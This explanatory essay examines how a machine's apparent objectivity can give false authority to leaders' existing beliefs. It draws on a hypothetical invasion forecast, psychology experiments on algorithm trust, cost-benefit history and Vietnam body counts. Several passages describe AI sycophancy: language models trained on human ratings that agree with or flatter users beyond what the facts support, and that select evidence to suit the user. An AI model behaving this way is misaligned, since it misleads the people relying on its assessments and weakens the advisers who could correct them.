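# How a machine's apparent objectivity can lend false authority to what leaders already believe

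## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

Governments and armies use computers to sort information and estimate what will happen next. When the result matches what the person in charge already thought, it may be good evidence, or it may be little more than the leader's own opinion in a cleaner format, and at a glance the two look alike. False authority is the extra weight that such a result receives beyond what it deserves as evidence. The problem is older than AI (the progress figures of the Vietnam War are the famous case), but AI systems have renewed it because they write fluent assessments on any question a leader asks.

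Suppose a defence minister has believed for some weeks that a neighbouring state is about to attack. The neighbour has moved four brigades to the border and calls it an exercise. The minister's office asks the ministry's AI system to assess the evidence that the exercise is cover for an invasion. Ten minutes later she has three tidy pages with a figure at the top, an 85 per cent chance of attack within the month. An adviser in the room has followed the neighbour's army for twenty years, and this looks to him like last year's exercise. Nobody has seen field hospitals or blood supplies moving up, and he would expect both before a real attack. An hour ago the minister would have called an attack likely. Now she says the system has confirmed it and asks for military options, and the adviser, seeing the number, doesn't voice his doubts.

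### The software in the room

The ministry's system is decision-support software, which sorts data or recommends options while a person makes the decision. Armies already rely on such software. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes American systems, now in operation, that analyse intelligence, recommend targets and present commanders with ranked courses of action. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that with one of them, the Maven Smart System, a US Army corps needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Forecasting a rival's next move is more ambitious than finding targets, but *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists attempts to predict adversaries' actions among the possible uses.

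The ICRC also gives an example with the minister's number, an 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, together with advice to hit it with long-range artillery. Engineers can check that figure by testing the tank recogniser on thousands of pictures of known vehicles and counting how often it is right when it reports 85 per cent. Nobody can check the minister's figure for an invasion this way, because this particular neighbour may have attacked once in living memory, or never.

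The minister's three pages of prose come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it answers a question by producing one likely word after another. *Bullshit & Botshit* (2025), an essay by a Royal Navy doctor on the British defence website Wavell Room, explains that a leading question therefore tends to get an answer that confirms its premise, because confirmation is the likeliest continuation. Developers go on adjusting a model after this first stage, which can make the tendency weaker or stronger. Unless the ministry has connected a separate forecasting program, the model produces the 85 in the same way as the sentence around it, though it may write out a good deal of working first.

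Part of the later adjustment relies on people who rate the model's answers, and people give higher ratings to answers that match their own beliefs. Training therefore rewards agreement, which leads to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the facts support. Parra-Orlandoni (2025), in *The Agreement Trap*, recalls asking an AI assistant to choose among three options and getting emphatic agreement with every one of them. The stakes are higher on the battlefield, where Kwik (2025) examines the problem in *Digital Yes-Men*. The Asser Institute's announcement of his article (2025) gives the example of an officer who reads that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

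### The claim in four links

Stated exactly, the worry is that a leader takes a machine's agreement for a neutral finding when the agreement owes something to her own view, becomes surer than the output warrants, and so loses the people who might have corrected her. Four things have to be true:

1. Neutrality: the leader, and the people around her, take the output to be neutral.
2. Dependence: the output is not in fact independent of what she already thought.
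3. Confidence: she becomes surer than the output warrants.
4. Silence: people who disagree stop speaking, or she overrules them on the strength of the output.

An essay in Wavell Room comes closest to stating the whole worry. It warns that AI can reinforce a commander's biases with "an alluring veneer of objective, data-driven authority", and argues that staff should become readier to challenge the commander as the commander grows more certain. Others have reached similar conclusions. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, on how sycophantic AI could validate predetermined choices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), published in an Indian military journal, includes a passage on AI as the commander's echo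 chamber. Laperruque (2026), writing about American police in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, connects neutrality with dependence. Software may slant a case summary towards what investigators suspect, and they will then present the summary as the work of an unbiased source. The trade publication TechTarget describes the same problem for a chief executive.

All of these arguments rest on plausibility. A British naval doctor and a Chinese army newspaper share the same fear, which is a reason to look into it but only weak evidence that what they fear actually happens.

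Two well-known habits of mind could drive the chain. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The minister would make an error of commission if she mobilised on a faulty estimate of 85 per cent, and an error of omission if she failed to respond to a real attack because the page read 5 per cent. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers must deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

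Confirmation bias is seeking, trusting and remembering evidence that fits what one already believes. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) cites the run-up to the Iraq War as an example, describing an intelligence apparatus that turned from inquiry to justifying a course already chosen.

In the minister's office, automation bias and confirmation bias would both lead her to accept the machine's figure, so the example can't show which is at work. If the figure had been 15 per cent, automation bias would have led her to trust the machine over her own view, while confirmation bias would have led her to find fault with the machine. The ICRC expects the two biases to combine, with people over-relying on an output especially when it fits their expectations. If that is right, the danger lies in outputs that match what officials already believe,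 and observing how officials treat machines in general will not reveal much about it.

The worry also assumes that a machine makes leaders surer of what they already believe than a human adviser would. A Wavell Room article compares the machine to a staff officer who senses which plan the commander prefers and stresses the evidence for it. But the minister knows that a staff officer would like to be promoted, so she can give his enthusiasm less weight. Software has no career, so she seems to have no such reason to give its output less weight. If a human aide would have made her just as sure, the problem is flattery in general, and the machine's apparent objectivity has added nothing to it.

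### How each link can fail

Suppose the minister does not think the machine is neutral. She knows that her own office worded the request, and she reads the three pages as a lawyer's brief for one side. The output still depends on her view. She may become more confident in that view because a good brief is persuasive, and she may overrule the adviser because she has the authority to do so. The outcome would be just as bad, but perceived objectivity would have played no part in it.

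Or suppose the forecast does not depend on what the minister believes. Analysts built the program two years ago without knowing her view, nobody has entered that view into it, and it works from satellite images that her office did not select. The 85 per cent is then independent evidence, so she should become surer of her view and the adviser a little less sure of theirs. She could still go too far by treating 85 per cent as 100, but much of what looked sinister in the first version of the scene is just her learning from evidence.

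So a rise in the minister's confidence doesn't by itself show that she is overconfident. She is overconfident only if she moved further than the 85 justified, which depends on how much more likely that number was if an attack was coming than if it wasn't. The adviser's silence doesn't by itself show a problem either, since he may have read the pages, found a point he had missed and changed his mind. The harm comes when he still disagrees but keeps quiet, or when he speaks up after everyone else has already settled the matter based on the number.

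A machine's output can also silence objections without making the leader more confident. A minister who is already certain might want the output for a meeting, where "the system gives 85 per cent" is harder to argue with than "I have a feeling about this". A researcher who measured only the minister's beliefs would find no effect, because the output changed how other people at the meeting responded.

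The human adviser may also speak up, though an AI might be hard to contradict. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) discusses this difficulty by imagining an AI adviser to the US National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. One expert consulted for the paper compared it to having Henry Kissinger in the room. But people do contradict authoritative figures, and some institutions try to make it safer. The American intelligence agencies have an ombudsperson who deals with complaints that politics has distorted an analysis. *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, which Zulauf wrote while holding that post, quotes a promise by Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, not to retaliate against people who failed to tell her what she wanted to hear. An adviser who trusts such a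 promise can ask where the 85 came from. The minister may remain too sure of herself, but she will at least have heard an objection.

The worry depends on four steps that can fail separately, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each step held independently in four cases out of five, all four would hold in about two cases out of five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). In practice the steps are related, since a minister or adviser who thinks the output is neutral is more likely to be swayed by it. All four could therefore hold more often than this estimate suggests, but the worry isn't nearly certain just because each step is plausible.

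### Two neighbouring problems

A machine can be wrong without confirming anything a leader already believes. The UK Post Office wrongfully prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, because it relied on a faulty accounting system. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias, since officials preferred the system's figures to the far likelier explanation that the figures were wrong. Missing data can also cause error. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recalls that the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days during the Cuban missile crisis, and that CIA analysts, without photographs, wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there. The analysts reasoned that the Soviets had never done such a thing before. Brenner argues that a system that had learned only from the past would tend to make the same mistake,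 whatever its user hoped to hear.

False authority doesn't require an error in the output. Every sentence in the minister's three pages could be true, but chosen by the model because it suited her. Marcus, in *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt*, quotes Princeton researchers who distinguish hallucination, in which the model fabricates a falsehood, from sycophancy, which biases the selection of what people see. Even if the forecast is right and the neighbour invades on Thursday, the minister will have been surer on Monday than her evidence allowed. Checking the software for accuracy is worth doing for other reasons, but it would not detect this biased selection.

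The worry also differs from the case of a leader who ignores the machine. Brenner's example is Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973, who was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Brenner thinks AI can't cure a closed mind. Such a leader's certainty doesn't come from the machine, so the machine's apparent objectivity can't be to blame for it. The two cases are harder to tell apart when a minister files away the outputs that read 15 per cent and circulates the one that reads 85.

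### When the machine unsettles the leader

The same technology could also challenge a leader's certainty. The Small Wars Journal essay proposes building an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would make commanders compare rival explanations, test each piece of evidence against every explanation, and replace "we feel strongly" with a number. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think AI could be used to attack a preferred strategy and widen the range of options. Even an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic model may do some of this without being designed to, because its answers contain information as well as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the information can outweigh the flattery.

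Leaders may instead distrust the machine. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical AI assistant, the experts wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations before they would trust it. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists present. The AI became "just another voice in the process". Kahn and colleagues note that a bias against automation can also do harm.

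Leaders often distrust human intelligence providers as well. *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier* (Skiadas, 2025) attributes this to a natural suspicion of sources of power that decision-makers don't control, and suggests that AI could help repair the relationship. Perhaps it could, but if a minister trusts her ministry's model because her office supplies its data and words its questions, that same control is a reason to give less weight to the model's output when it matches her view.

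The adviser could ask the same system for evidence that the exercise is routine, and a sycophantic model may well give him three confident pages of his own. The minister would then have two contradictory answers from one machine, and it would be hard to keep calling either of them neutral. This depends on the adviser having access to the system and being willing to show the minister his pages.

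## Why do numbers and machines look neutral, and why do leaders want that?

The 85 per cent at the top of the minister's pages looks neutral because people tend to treat a result as fair when somebody reached it by a rule that anyone else could have followed. This ideal is older than computers. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison wrote about it as mechanical objectivity, which means reaching results by fixed rules that leave no room for personal judgement. They traced it through scientific atlases, the picture books that taught botanists and anatomists what a typical specimen looks like. An eighteenth-century atlas maker would draw a perfect leaf that he had never seen, and thought of tidying up nature as part of his job. By the later nineteenth century, many of his successors had come to distrust their own tidying and preferred a photograph, flaws and all, because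 it gave them less chance to improve on the specimen.

The photographer still chooses which leaf to photograph, though. Similarly, a program that always produces the same figure from the same satellite images would stop an analyst from nudging the figure on the day, but somebody still chose the images. The minister's language model lacks even that safeguard, because there is no rule connecting the evidence to the 85 that an outsider could check.

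### Why the Army engineers needed numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often calculate because they are weak, not because calculation gives better answers. Officials can simply give their judgement when others respect it, but when powerful outsiders distrust them, they adopt strict rules of calculation so that they can claim the decision wasn't really theirs. Actuaries in Victorian Britain, who worked out the finances of life insurance, were secure enough to fight off attempts to impose standard rules on them, and insisted that their work needed trained discretion.

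Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, the branch of the US Army that builds dams, levees and harbours for civilian use. The Corps defended its projects with cost-benefit analysis. Planners put a dollar value on a project's benefits, such as electricity, cheaper freight and avoided flood damage, and divided the total by the project's cost. A project needed a ratio above 1.0 (Surfing Complexity, *Book review trust in numbers*, 2024). Suppose a dam would cost $10 million and prevent $8 million of flood damage. Its ratio is 0.8, so the Corps should turn it down. If the planners add $3 million for boating on the new lake, the ratio becomes 1.1 and the dam passes.

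The US Army Corps of Engineers began to standardise its routine economic procedures in the 1920s, according to the National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004). Congress then wrote a cost-benefit test into the Flood Control Act of 1936, which counted benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue", a phrase broad enough to include almost anyone a project helped.

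In the chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter writes that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need of standard methods. About 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the Corps. They had business to protect, since public dams produce electricity and public waterways carry freight.

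The Corps wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California for flood control, while the Bureau of Reclamation, which supplied water to western farms, wanted to build it for irrigation. Each agency's analysis favoured its own claim. The label mattered to the farmers because they had to repay the government for irrigation works but not for flood control. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an account of the method by the campaign group The Corner House, points out that American engineers were also more exposed to challenge from elected politicians than their counterparts in France or Britain. Cost-benefit analysis came more out of bureaucratic need than economic theory. Engineers were practising it before economists took it up, as Porter (2007) stresses in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*.

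In Surfing Complexity's summary of Porter's story, the process was supposed to be objective, but the numbers were negotiable and changed with the politics. When planners can raise a ratio from 0.8 to 1.1 by counting boats, the ratio mostly justifies a dam that somebody already wants. The 1.0 rule probably also constrained the Corps a little. An engineer could cite it to a congressman whose bad project fell short, and the railroads' experts could hold the Corps to its written rules about what counted as a benefit.

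The numbers didn't end the arguments. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe the Chehalis Basin in Washington state, where people have fought over flood control for more than a century. Cost-benefit analysis failed to calm that dispute and even contributed to the deadlock, and they consider the case typical. People can still oppose a figure, then, but some are better equipped to do so than others. The railroads could pay for their own experts, while the adviser in the minister's office has only his experience and perhaps ten minutes.

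### The machine heuristic

A number produced by a computer also seems to come from nobody in particular. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, proposed that people apply a machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that a machine is more accurate and less biased than a person. His evidence was an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, but the researchers said the stories had been chosen by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. People rated the stories as better when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them.

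Sundar says the probable reason is that readers assumed a computer would have no ideological bias. But the favourite source overall in the same experiment was "other users". Few people would call a crowd of strangers objective, so perceived objectivity (how neutral and unbiased people take an adviser to be) can't be the only thing that makes a source persuasive.

Sundar also expected that a human-like interface would weaken the heuristic. If he was right, a chatbot that jokes and apologises should seem less neutral than a table of figures with the same information. The minister sees only three tidy pages, without the chat that might have made them seem less neutral.

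People differ in how strongly they hold the heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure it, using three studies with 1,129 people in total. The words people attached to machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" is the closest of these to neutral, and someone could easily think a machine is expert without thinking it is fair. A machine label also doesn't always raise trust. In *Man vs. Machine?* (Tandoc, Lim and Wu), 420 people in Singapore read news articles credited to an algorithm, a human or both, and the study found no overall difference in how credible the source seemed.

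### Leaning on algorithms, and dropping them

Ratings of news stories are a long way from decisions. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far advice moves people. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and then made a second estimate. The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

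Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes her guess to 153 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

In the first experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound below the actual weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people. Both descriptions were accurate, because people made the guesses and averaging them is a simple algorithm. Two more experiments used the same method with pop songs and romantic attraction.

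| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues found this tendency in an experiment about dating, but when they showed the materials to 119 researchers, the researchers on average predicted the opposite result.

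The label also affected confidence. Participants in the first experiment estimated the chance that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. Their average estimate rose from about 71 to 75 per cent after advice attributed to people, and from about 71 to 80 per cent after the same advice attributed to "an algorithm". The larger increase is close to what we would expect if the worry about leaders is right.

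The advice was almost perfect, though, so the label didn't give it false authority. Even the people who trusted the algorithm moved less than halfway towards its advice, and the label brought them closer to giving it the weight it deserved. The experimenters also didn't arrange for the advice to match what people already thought, so the results can't show selective adherence, which is following advice only when it fits one's prior belief.

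People also like their own opinions. In another experiment, 88 per cent of participants preferred to stake their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred the algorithm's to their own. In the last experiment, 70 American national-security professionals heavily discounted advice whether it came from an algorithm or from other people.

Four years earlier, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had reported what looks like the reverse. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when you know it is better than the alternative. In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true answer after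 each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, saw both sets, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

The model was the better bet for every group. The human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human forecast, and they were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 610 of them saw the model do better. Seeing a human make mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

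The two sets of results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to start with some trust in an algorithm but, once they see it make mistakes, lose that trust faster than they would lose trust in a person. A minister, unlike the admissions officers in the laboratory, doesn't learn the true outcome after every forecast, so she may go on trusting the machine simply because nobody can show her its errors.

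The algorithm label also sways people more when a task is hard. In three experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate the number of people in a photograph. They were given advice labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight people gave the advice, and about 0.04 more when the photograph was hard to count. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight under both labels, but the drop was larger when they thought it came from an algorithm.

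The participants weren't simply obeying the machine, since they could look at the photograph again, see that the number was absurd and rate the algorithm lower. The minister has no comparable way to check the number.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. The reviewers found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't require attention to an individual's circumstances. Fraud detection meets both conditions, but therapy and job interviews don't.

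In one check in the supplement to that review, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, when both conditions held. When either or both failed, they preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.70 standard deviations. Results also vary a great deal between studies. Even for capable AI on impersonal tasks, the review's expected range for a new result ran from a modest preference for humans to a fairly strong one for AI. A separate review of consumer research by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), with 76,142 participants, found a slight aversion to AI on average (0.21 standard deviations), which also depended strongly on context.

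Forecasting an invasion can look like a job for a machine or for a human expert. It can involve sorting through thousands of satellite images, which seems suited to a machine, and judging whether a particular president is bluffing, which seems suited to someone who has studied him for twenty years. An official who wants people to accept the resulting figure would probably have more success by emphasizing the images.

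### What people say when somebody asks who should decide

Surveys give some support to that guess. In a study published in October 2025, researchers asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. Briefly describing the human's expertise raised that majority by only 3 percentage points. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm cut it by 11, and describing both cut it by 8.

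*In Praise of Computation* reports a smaller set of preliminary findings, in which people divided about equally between human and algorithm. Once they learned something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, while others, also a significant number, didn't change their minds.

These answers are about who should make a decision, and the minister would still make hers, with the machine as an adviser. Someone who would hate to see an algorithm declare war might still feel reassured to hear that a human had declared it after consulting one. A majority preference for human decision-makers is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine's support helps a human decision-maker.

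### Why a leader might want the figure anyway

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather more information than they use, commission reports and then decide without reading them, and collect evidence for decisions they have already made. They thought this odd behaviour made some sense, because where people admire reasoned choice, visibly gathering information is a way to show competence, whether or not it changes the choice. Christina Boswell later studied how governments in Europe used research on immigration, and distinguished two purposes. An agency may use research to show that it is fit to run a policy at all, or to strengthen one position in a dispute.

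Both are symbolic uses of knowledge, in which officials use research or figures to justify a decision or display competence rather than to reach the decision. A minister who wants the 85 per cent only to win over a meeting is using it this way. One test is whether she would still have gone ahead if the figure had been 15. If so, the figure served only to persuade her colleagues, and any false authority it has depends on how they take it.

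Critics of algorithms in government argue that using an algorithm to support a contested choice makes the choice look technical and lets the official blame the algorithm if it goes wrong. They call this mathwashing. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found this charge in several prize-winning and bestselling books. They quote a scenario from the legal scholar Harry Surden, in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high computer-generated risk score. The defendant commits another crime, and everyone can see the score that the judge ignored. Surden concludes that following the score is safer for the judge, because she can point to it afterwards.

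### Does the excuse work?

Ozer and colleagues tested this by giving 2,765 Americans a story much like Surden's, in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed or rejected it. Respondents then said how much they blamed the judge.

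Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. If mathwashing worked, they would have blamed her less. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the judge's share. A judge who overruled the algorithm got about 6 points more blame than one who decided alone. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer made no significant difference to how much respondents blamed the judge.

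These effects are small, and the researchers' second study, on a new sample, found no significant difference between a judge with an algorithm and a judge without one. The second study suggested that the excuse fails because some respondents thought a judge who went along with the algorithm had given up her duty to use her own judgement, and they blamed her more for it. People who generally trust experts tended to blame her more for overruling the algorithm.

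Algorithms did not protect the politicians in two real scandals. In 2020 the British government scrapped exam grades that an algorithm had predicted for school leavers, after widespread criticism. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned because officials, relying partly on a biased algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of child-benefit fraud. But scandals are a poor sample, because there is no scandal to report when an algorithm quietly helps a minister get a doubtful policy accepted.

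The experiment has a similar gap. Ozer and colleagues measured blame after a death, but didn't ask whether respondents would have found the judge's decision more reasonable before anyone knew the outcome. The minister who says "the system gives 85 per cent" in Tuesday's meeting needs acceptance at that earlier stage. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that the public lets officials shift blame onto algorithms, but weaker evidence against the claim that an algorithm makes a decision look more technical.

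Officials may believe an algorithm will shield them from blame even if the public doesn't accept that excuse. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for releasing a defendant who reoffends if the algorithm recommended leniency. Her figure alone doesn't rule out that they simply found the recommendation informative. But if her explanation is right, the judges changed their decisions to gain a protection that the survey experiments suggest the public wouldn't have given them.

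## What did the progress figures do in Vietnam?

The United States fought in Vietnam to keep a non-communist government in power in the south. Its enemies were the North Vietnamese army and the southern communist guerrillas whom Americans called the Viet Cong. American officers and officials counted nearly everything about the war, and for years they told the public that the counts showed progress. After the Tet Offensive, when the communists attacked all over South Vietnam at once at the end of January 1968, many Americans stopped believing the official account of the war.

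People still tell this story as a warning about leaders who trust numbers too much. It is unusually easy to check because the government has since released many secret papers. Historians can often compare what an official told the press with what he told colleagues at the time, and see who overruled whom.

### McNamara and the early statistics

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, began his career by using statistics to help manage American air operations in the Second World War. According to Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, McNamara told the reporter Neil Sheehan in May 1962 that "Every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". (Ford had been one of the CIA's Vietnam analysts, and he warns readers that this may colour his history.)

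Two months later McNamara told a conference that, on a conservative estimate, the Viet Cong would be finished as a significant force by late 1965. He based this date on a guess by General Paul Harkins, who led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. When McNamara asked how long victory would take, Harkins said about a year from the time South Vietnam's forces were fully operational, and McNamara allowed three years to be safe.

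In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics that McNamara treated as authoritative to show that the war was going badly. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the war, reports that he was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again. By December he was admitting that the war was going badly. His reliance on numbers helped people who disagreed with him, because they could challenge him with his own measures, which would have been harder if he had relied on instinct.

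Leaders could also get their own opinion back as an official finding without much help from numbers. In February 1963 the intelligence agencies drafted a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement for the president and his advisers, which described poor morale, weak leadership and communist agents inside South Vietnam's army. John McCone, the director of the CIA, found the draft too gloomy. Because he outranked the analysts, he could get it changed by telling them to seek the views of senior policymakers. The final version, in April, presented the policymakers' own view that the situation was improving as the agencies' judgement. McCone later told President Kennedy that the estimate had indicated the United States could win.

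### Attrition and the crossover point

In earlier wars, generals could follow their progress on a map. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944 measured their progress by troops ashore and ground taken, and by the number of hedgerows when the advance slowed. South Vietnam had no front line. American troops could clear a valley, but the guerrillas would come back after they left. Washington also didn't let the army launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos.

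The alternative was attrition, which means wearing the enemy down. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the Secretary of State gave General William Westmoreland, who had replaced Harkins, a list of goals for the year. One was to destroy enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put new men into the field. The reasoning is simple arithmetic:

enemy strength next month = strength this month + new men − losses

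The crossover point is when the enemy's army starts to shrink because it loses more men than it gains. Suppose an army of 280,000 gains 8,000 men a month and loses 10,000. It has passed the crossover point, but at that rate it would take more than eleven years to disappear. The plan therefore depended on the communists realizing that they would eventually lose and giving up.

Americans could not see enemy recruits joining up in a village at night. Enemy losses were easier to estimate than recruitment because soldiers could count at least some of the dead, and this "body count" became the main source for the loss estimates.

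Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, thinks MACV's worst mistakes were greatly underestimating how many deaths the North Vietnamese would accept and how well they could control their losses by choosing when to fight. Even a perfectly accurate body count would not have corrected these mistakes.

### How soldiers made a body count

After a fight, the soldiers who held the ground looked for enemy dead, and their unit radioed a number to headquarters. MACV added up the reports. For every 100 known dead, it added 28 more to allow for men who would later die of their wounds or never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35.

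H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, led a battalion in Vietnam. He remembered callers asking him for the body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, so an officer would say 250 to get rid of them. MACV's adjustment would have turned those 250 invented deaths into about 338 enemy losses.

A low body count could cost an officer his promotion. Askonas points out that officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months, which was too short to win over a district but long enough to report a lot of dead. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts that Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard a colonel telling a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find.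 Some officers counted civilians as enemy soldiers. In a 1970 Army study quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers commonly said "Nobody out there believes the body count", and they described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough.

During Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. A gap that large suggests that many of the people counted were unarmed or did not exist, although the communists may have carried some weapons away. Officials trying to win over the villagers were furious at the division's methods, but the Army promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command.

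Askonas uses Goodhart's law to explain the problem: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law applied to more than body counts. American advisers judged South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons, so the patrols went where there were the most boats instead of where smugglers were most likely to be.

In the field, officers used the body count mainly to satisfy their immediate superiors. The major who reported 250 bodies didn't have to believe the figure, and neither did his colonel, as long as the colonel's superior accepted it.

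### What the generals said afterwards

In 1974 Kinnard, by then a professor of political science, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. He promised them anonymity, and about 111 of them (64 per cent) replied. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, reports that 61 per cent of respondents said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compared enemy dead with American dead, a misleading way to estimate progress. Jones also reports that 68 per cent thought the war's objectives had been less clear than they should have been. HistoryNet gives their views on search and destroy, the tactic of hunting down enemy units: 38 per cent called it sound, 26 per cent thought it had been sound only at first, and 32 per cent thought it unsound.

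History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes a general who wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their commands. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said separately that he hadn't known his division's body count and hadn't much cared.

The generals answered after American combat troops had gone home, when it was easier to be critical, and more than a third of those asked did not reply. "Often inflated" also does not indicate by how much. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is much stronger than the answer he had published.

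Still, the count was supposed to inform these generals, and most of those who replied did not trust it. They said so anonymously and too late to matter. When Kinnard's book came out in 1977, Westmoreland telephoned him several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, but Kinnard wouldn't tell him.

### Was the total actually too high?

Askonas thinks that the overall count of enemy dead kept by MACV, the American command in Vietnam, was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. *The War in Numbers* accepts that officers exaggerated wildly but argues that the total may still have been about right, because so many communist soldiers died where no American could count them. Some died of disease or under bombing, and comrades carried away the bodies of others. After the war, Vietnam's government put communist losses at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. The Americans claimed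 to have killed 851,000 between 1965 and 1972, which doesn't obviously conflict with those figures.

The two accounts agree on the total but not on the reason. Askonas says the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, which officers assessed conservatively. According to *The War in Numbers*, inspecting bombed areas was seldom practical. If invented bodies offset bodies that nobody found, the total was right by luck, and nobody in Saigon could have known it. Even a correct total would have been little help in judging whether a particular division was doing well.

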